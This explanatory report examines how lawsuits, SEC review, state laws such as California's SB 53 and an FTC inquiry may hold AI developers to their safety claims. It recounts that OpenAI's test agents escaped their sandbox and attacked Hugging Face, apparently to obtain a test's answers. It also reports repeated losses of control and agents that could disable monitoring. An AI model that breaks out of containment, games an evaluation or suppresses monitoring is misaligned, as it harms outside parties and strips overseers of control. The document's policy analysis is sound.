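As of early December 2026, no shareholder was publicly known to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI over statements about the safety of their models. The closest shareholder suits so far concern Tesla's cars. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Tesla and Elon Musk of overstating how safe and capable the company's driver-assistance software was. In August 2025 other shareholders sued Tesla in Texas, alleging that it hid the dangers of its self-driving taxis.

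A suit against Anthropic already would be surprising, because the company had been public for just over two weeks and investors rarely sue until a share price has fallen and they have found something false. Anthropic's investors have until about November 2029 to bring a section 11 claim.

### OpenAI's planned offering and the letters to the SEC

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the SEC in June 2026. Two campaigns have asked the SEC to make the company disclose more, but neither has focused on how OpenAI tests its models.

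The first came from ten Republican-led states before OpenAI had submitted anything. On 12 May, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others wrote to the SEC's chair about Sam Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They argued that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" once OpenAI joined the stock indexes those funds follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They also accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*.

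The attorneys general wanted OpenAI to explain how its board had reviewed those deals and how it would manage Altman's conflicts of interest after the offering. The *OpenAI Report Card* put Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The attorneys general also asked for the board's findings about his candour when it dismissed him in November 2023, according to Beecher Local's *McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* (2026). That request matters for safety too, because directors cannot supervise a dangerous product if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

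EyesOnOpenAI, the California coalition, sent the second letter, asking the SEC to delay the offering, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks in its governance. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explained the coalition's reasons. They pointed out that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's board. They also warned that if the nonprofit had received too little in the 2025 restructuring, a court could make the company give it more shares, reducing other investors' stakes.

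Those are risks to investors, and the SEC can ask about them. Its staff review a draft S-1, send the company questions and can hold up the offering until they are satisfied with the answers. But the SEC judges whether a company has told investors enough, and it cannot block an offering because the company's structure is bad for the public. Aguilar and Bracy noted that the SEC had proposed to require less disclosure from companies with high valuations, and OpenAI could be worth up to $1 trillion.

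OpenAI has not published a definition of the "safety and security issues" on which its directors may consider only the mission. The coalition's members raised this point only in passing, but it may be their best chance of learning something about safety. Investors need to know when the directors may ignore investors' financial interests, so the SEC could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain the phrase. Its answer would then be part of a document for which the directors are personally liable.

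An omission can be hard for outsiders to challenge. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC in 2026 about the S-1 of SpaceX, which had bought xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the filing omitted the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. SOC could write to the SEC but could not sue, because it owned no SpaceX shares.

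Critics of OpenAI may have little time to study its filing. A company that submits its S-1 confidentially need not publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic published its filing 23 days before it set its offering price.

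## Consumer protection suits and legally required safety frameworks

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the safety of their tests. The state relied on laws that apply to almost any business, not on its power to supervise charities. Under a newer law, SB 53, California can also fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks. These laws let the state act on promises that OpenAI never wrote into its certificate of incorporation, but a developer can avoid much of the risk by promising less.

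### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, software that uses tools and completes many steps with little human direction. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet, but about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

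Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five of its customers' datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Citing Hugging Face's technical report, state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the agents carried out more than 17,000 hostile actions, some through another provider's system that they had already taken over. OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI.

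### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about how it tests models. OpenAI had said that its monitoring was robust, that its sandboxes (closed test environments) were strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage, and that its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

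The assurance of constant oversight looks easiest to disprove, because OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is much vaguer, and OpenAI could defend it by showing that it had some safeguards and thought them adequate.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is troubling, but whether it misled anyone depends on OpenAI's wording. Readers would assume 27 was the full count if OpenAI wrote "we found 27 incidents", but not if it wrote "here are 27 examples".

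*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other labs may be a fair objection to suing OpenAI alone, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI described its own precautions falsely.

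### Why the state used consumer law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in most of the law, because the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Investors suing over a safety policy on a website would usually have to prove all three.

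The law also covers more than advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court let a man sue over press releases and letters in which Nike defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike was making factual claims about its own business to sell its products. OpenAI's blog posts about testing could meet the same description, since customers who connect its agents to their computers care whether OpenAI can control those agents.

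Bonta can sue the company directly under consumer law for what its staff did, whereas a charity-law case would have had to focus on the nonprofit's directors.

The first page of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, and its opening paragraphs mention neither the California memorandum nor OpenAI's charitable mission.

The memorandum would have been a poor basis for this suit because it sets no penalty for a breach, but it could be useful as evidence. If OpenAI reassured Bonta's office about testing at the meetings the memorandum requires, and its internal records contradict what it said, a judge might be less willing to trust the company's current assurances.

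### How large the penalties could be

Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices. The total penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the judge counts as one violation.

| One violation for each | Number | Most that the two defendants could owe |
|---|---|---|
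| Loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| User who saw a misleading statement (an invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per deceptive communication, and the appeals court accepted about 240,000 violations. To count violations the same way, Bonta would need records of who received OpenAI's assurances.

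Any penalty against the foundation would come out of a charity's money. A judge could limit this by making the company pay most of the penalty, which would also be fairer because the company runs the tests.

### How fast a court could act

Under consumer law, the state can get an injunction quickly, but getting money takes longer. If the state shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that waiting would harm the public more than an early injunction would harm the defendant. A judge decides the whole case without a jury, even when the state seeks penalties. Even so, the Johnson & Johnson case took almost six years from the first complaint to the ruling on appeal.

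The state has four years to bring an unfair-competition claim, compared with ten for most charity claims. Bonta sued four months after the attack, well within that limit, but the limit would rule out a penalty for a misleading safety statement that nobody discovered for five years.

OpenAI's best defence against an injunction may be that it has already fixed the problem. In a report on 26 August it described more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. A court need not forbid conduct that has stopped and is unlikely to resume. Bonta replies that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the August measures may not have been enough.

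### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. Members of the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves", the California Attorney General's Office wrote in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

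The nuisance claim could give the state more control over OpenAI's testing than any promise in the company's filings. A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to remove the danger, and the order could specify how OpenAI must isolate its models or when it must stop a test. Delay in suing is also no defence when the state seeks to end a public nuisance.

But the theory is new. OpenAI can reply that its agents broke into the systems of particular companies, which can sue for themselves, and that a risk of future attacks does not yet interfere with anyone's rights. In the closest California precedent, an appeals court in 2017 upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But the paint was already in thousands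 of homes, while another escape by OpenAI's models may never happen.

### Other states and private groups

Almost any state whose residents use ChatGPT can apply its consumer law to OpenAI, though only Delaware and California closely supervise the company's nonprofit. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and warned that it may have broken consumer-protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, which its Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

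States have also sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's Office sued the foundation and the company in June under the state's deceptive-practices law. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits that shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states accuse the company of hurting children and giving adults dangerous advice, among other things. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

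Private groups can also sue under California's law, though on narrower terms. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties, and they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's supreme court made this loss easier for organisations to show by ruling that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count.

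The nonprofits quote the warning about uninsurable disasters in Anthropic's share prospectus against the company. They also cite statements about the danger of AI by the heads of several of the companies. Such warnings help protect a company from investors' claims, but in a suit over unfair practices they can help show that the company knew about the danger and carried on.

The same candour makes it harder to argue that the companies deceived anyone, so the nonprofits will probably have to persuade a judge that developing the models is itself unfair or unlawful. A judge would hesitate to stop five companies' research on that basis, and would more easily accept Bonta's narrower claim that OpenAI described its tests inaccurately.

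### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as the danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

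A framework must explain, among other things, how the developer:

- decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, and what it does then;
- uses outside experts to assess the risks;
- protects its models' weights from theft;
- manages the risks of models it uses only internally, including models that get around human oversight.

When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

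SB 53 lets developers set their own safety rules. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Once a developer has chosen its rules, breaking them is a violation, even if no one was harmed or deceived.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to publish a required document or makes misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The law also bars retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks.

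The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to escape controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack or most of its 80 losses of control.

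SB 53 could still apply to the attack through OpenAI's internal policies, which Bonta accuses the company of breaking. If OpenAI's published framework included those policies, breaking them would also have violated SB 53.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

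Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028, it will also require large developers to pay for an annual independent audit, making it the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can see internal test records, so they should catch violations that a watchdog reading public reports would miss.

### The missing risk tiers

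The Midas Project tested SB 53 in September 2026 by comparing OpenAI's recent releases with the Frontier Governance Framework the company had published in May. The framework committed OpenAI to assigning every new model a risk tier for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It set out three tiers, each with its own precautions.

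OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The accompanying reports gave no tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. OpenAI said the newer framework explains how its existing practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

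That answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI assessed the risk and published a rating, though on a different scale. It is weak for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but then it would have to explain why it left the results out of reports that must summarise such assessments. These omissions matter more because OpenAI released the full GPT-5.6 and Astra in the same summer that its agents escaped.

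OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier. The larger amount is less than 0.2% of the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in one funding round in 2024. Bonta's November suit is the closest known official response, and its first page does not cite SB 53.

### Whether a developer can escape by rewriting its framework

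A developer can change its framework at any time. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed version within 30 days and give its reasons, but no official has to approve the change. OpenAI could delete the tiers and would no longer have to apply them to future models, though it would remain liable for the models it had already released.

OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which singles out the same four dangers as OpenAI's own framework and also calls for risk tiers. If OpenAI removed the tiers from its framework to avoid fines in California, it could have to answer to European regulators.

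Developers can also avoid being bound, less visibly, by wording their commitments vaguely from the start. A developer that commits to "test every model for loss of control and publish the score before release" breaks its framework if it releases a model without publishing a score. One that commits to "assess loss of control where appropriate" can nearly always claim to have complied. The law penalises the first developer and not the second, even though the first has probably done more for safety.

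OpenAI has already had one dispute over wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February on an earlier complaint from the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said this rating meant OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have added them. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. If such a dispute went to court, a judge would have to decide what the framework meant, and looser wording gives a developer more readings it can defend.

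SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover. A developer cannot leave out internal use, for example, but it can cover the subject in two vague paragraphs. Illinois's audits will not help much with this, because a vague commitment gives an auditor little to check.

The best remedy would be for lawmakers to require a few minimum commitments, such as publishing a loss-of-control assessment for every major model. Developers would then gain no advantage from writing a weaker framework than a competitor's. Any tests lawmakers chose might soon become outdated, so it would be better for the law to specify what developers must assess and let them choose the method.

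### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has also begun to examine AI developers' safety claims. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic warned the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the agency may close the inquiry without bringing a case.

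The FTC can act against any statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it does not have to prove intent. It could therefore treat a safety framework as deceptive if the developer was not following it. Its authority is mostly limited to organisations that operate for profit, so it could pursue Anthropic or OpenAI's for-profit company more easily than the OpenAI Foundation.

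The Federal Trade Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. A similar order against an AI developer could turn a voluntary safety promise into a federal obligation that the company could not remove by editing its website.
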